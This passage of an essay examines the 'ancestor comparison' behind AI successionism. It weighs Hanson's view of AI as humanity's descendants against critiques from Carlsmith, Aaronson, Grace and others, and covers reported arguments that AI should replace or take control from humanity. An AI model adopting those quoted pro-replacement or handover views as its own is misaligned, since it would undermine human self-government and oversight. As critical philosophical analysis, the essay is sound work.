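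Carlsmith names several assumptions that people could reject or soften. Smart agents may not all seek power. The future may not belong to minds that pursue one set of values to the extreme. Goals that are nearly right may stay close to the right ones for longer than the theory predicts. Moral reflection may be more constrained than anti-realists suppose, or humans may reach similar values when they reflect. He calls that last possibility a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. If it were true of humans but not of AI systems, it would give Mowshowitz the difference he needs.

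Carlsmith also thinks the question puts too much weight on values and too little on power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from imposing their values as a dictator. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, yet few people would rather share the Earth with 800 million others than with 8 billion. But Carlsmith warns that a world of many competing AI systems could still be terrible if none of them cared about us, because those who hold good values need enough power to protect them.

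This is a strong reply to anyone who fears any difference between our descendants' values and ours, and it partly restores the comparison. Our ancestors' values differed from ours by far more than a slight mutation, and most of us don't think the world lost all its worth as values changed. But nobody in that time had the power to push a single set of values to its limit, so we can't tell from history whether value would survive that.

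### Who counts as a descendant

In his Quillette essay, Hanson argues that fear of AI is an evolutionary mistake. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, including very different ones, and he thinks wariness makes sense only towards rivals who already exist. He imagines someone who wants to ban emigration from Earth because settlers in space might one day dominate the people who stayed. Nobody lives in space yet, so the settlers would be our descendants spreading out. He says AI systems would similarly spread out into a space of possible minds.

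*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a descendant as a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to cause more such things in turn. Hanson accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, as are a computer virus you write and a novelist who imitates you. But he doesn't consider them very valuable descendants, because they share little with you or soon stop spreading.

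Because the definition is so broad, Hanson also ranks descendants by how much they are worth indulging. He favors those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AI does well by these standards. But pushing aside human children would count against an AI as harm to other descendants, and Hanson and his critics disagree about whether AI would do this.

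One commenter on the post replied that people love particular human beings and humanity in general, but rarely care about descendants as such. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) separates two questions that the word "descendant" tends to merge: which later systems are compatible with a change, and which ones people recognise as continuing the original's identity. Hanson's definition may answer the first question, but the ancestor comparison depends on the second.

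His appeal to natural selection is weaker still. Aaronson objected that only moral reasoning can show which loyalties we ought to have. Another reader gave the example of an animal that adopts infants at random from its whole species. The habit wouldn't spread, because the adopted infants are no more likely to carry it than any others. Much the same is true of a person who supports AI systems in general, whether or not they inherited anything from that person.

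Most people would also have no part in making these successors. A reader of Hanson's asked how people would feel if one family from a foreign culture became the ancestors of everyone on Earth. Human ancestry mixes fairly quickly, since each of us has up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, whereas a few companies decide what goes into an advanced AI. Hanson can answer that the AI's training material comes from millions of writers. But a shepherd who speaks a language with few speakers and has never posted anything online contributes almost nothing to it, and even a prolific blogger has much less influence on the AI than a parent has on a child's upbringing.

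### Outlived or killed

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson observes that descendants have always changed their priorities and won conflicts with their ancestors, who still made great sacrifices for them. But children mostly win by outliving their parents. If a widow wants to keep the family farm and her son sells it after her funeral, he gets his way without harming her.

In the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a talk between Grace and Hanson, one reader mocked Hanson's view as being that we should be fairly relaxed about being murdered within ten years because we can't guarantee our values will last. The reply was that Hanson expects AI systems to start out somewhat human-like and become strange only later. He admits that older minds can't count on a peaceful retirement if a decade brings as much change as a thousand years do now, but he asks his critics how sure they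 are that biological descendants who changed as fast wouldn't kill them too.

The question is a good one, but someone can answer it by fearing both kinds of descendant. We can't take comfort from history, because no generation has lived alongside descendants separated from it by thousands of years of change.

Hanson trusts law. He told Aaronson that people moving abroad ask whether the country has stable courts and respects property, not whether its residents share their values. Aaronson replied that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have been wise to look at the culture as well as the laws.

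One of Carlsmith's readers compares us to Neanderthals wondering whether they would still be around today. The reader doesn't think their disappearance is significant evidence that the world took a much worse course. That may be right, but a Neanderthal who feared that his kind would disappear was correct, whatever we think of the people who came after. The record behind the ancestor-condemnation argument comes from people like Livy, whose successors outlived him. If our situation is closer to the Neanderthal's, that record doesn't apply to our main complaint.

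### Heirs and replacements

Some people now openly defend replacing humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that humans carry for now, and asks whether we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI can take it much further. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that humans don't need to survive, because AI systems were trained on human writing and so the human spirit will in some sense live on.

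Only the researcher's argument relies on the successor being descended from us. Faggella would have just as much reason to welcome a machine built by aliens, provided it was conscious and spread further than we could. So the comparison with our ancestors doesn't support his argument, and he has to show that the successor would be better by a standard we should accept. The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. She agrees with Faggella's side that people won't look the same in a million years, and thinks humanists have yet to say which changes they would welcome.

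*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* takes a harder line, holding that people may protect themselves and their lineage even if somebody has proved that something else would be "more optimal". This is a good argument for resisting being killed but a poor one for resisting all change in values, since older people in any era could have used it against their own grandchildren.

Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, rejects any takeover that kills humans or disregards their interests, but he finds it plausible that humans might be better off with trustworthy AI systems in control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, complains that even optimistic versions of this future leave little room for people to govern themselves. This dispute is about who should hold power, and it would remain even if the AI systems shared our values exactly.

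In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that many technologists who reject replacement by AI still want to give way to posthumans, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves. A continuous line of descent reassures people. Aaronson has little in common with himself at age two, but identifies with that child because all the ages in between connect them. Still, a chain of uploads could end up as far from our values as any machine, so continuity doesn't show that the result would be good.

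The growing number of people who defend this view is also weak evidence for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) examines why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true. For instance, people who build AI for a living have an obvious motive to believe that they are creating humanity's successor.

### Hard to judge or bad

Distance can make future values hard for us to judge, and it can also make them bad. These two effects bear differently on the ancestor-condemnation argument. Hanson often stresses the difficulty of judging. He says our past choices show what we prefer among familiar options but are a poor guide to what we would prefer among very unfamiliar ones. You might not mind if people forgot a particular song, as long as they still liked hip hop. You might give up hip hop if they kept music, and perhaps even music if they kept something complex and difficult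 that they enjoyed. He can find no principle for deciding where to stop.

Some very distant futures are still easy to judge. Grace was sure she wouldn't like a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger, with nobody there to experience it. Hanson said he would be disappointed to see only uniformity as far as the horizon. So we can't dismiss every condemnation of a distant future as a failure of imagination.

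If a future really is hard to judge, our condemnation may not be evidence that it is bad. But as the test with error rates showed, the starting estimate then doesn't change, and distance may also have raised that estimate. If small changes are bad 30% of the time and enormous ones 80% of the time, someone who completely ignores his own horror should still think an enormous change is 80% likely to be bad.

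Nobody knows the real figures, and a moral realist who expects later minds to discover more might put the second figure below 30%. To defend that estimate, he would need to explain what keeps values from going wrong as they move away from ours. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* asks why someone who expects to agree with future AI systems in fifty years, without being tricked or addicted, doesn't agree with them already. Agreeing now would make sense if he expected them to persuade him with good reasons. If he expects only to get used to them, his future agreement is no evidence that they are right.
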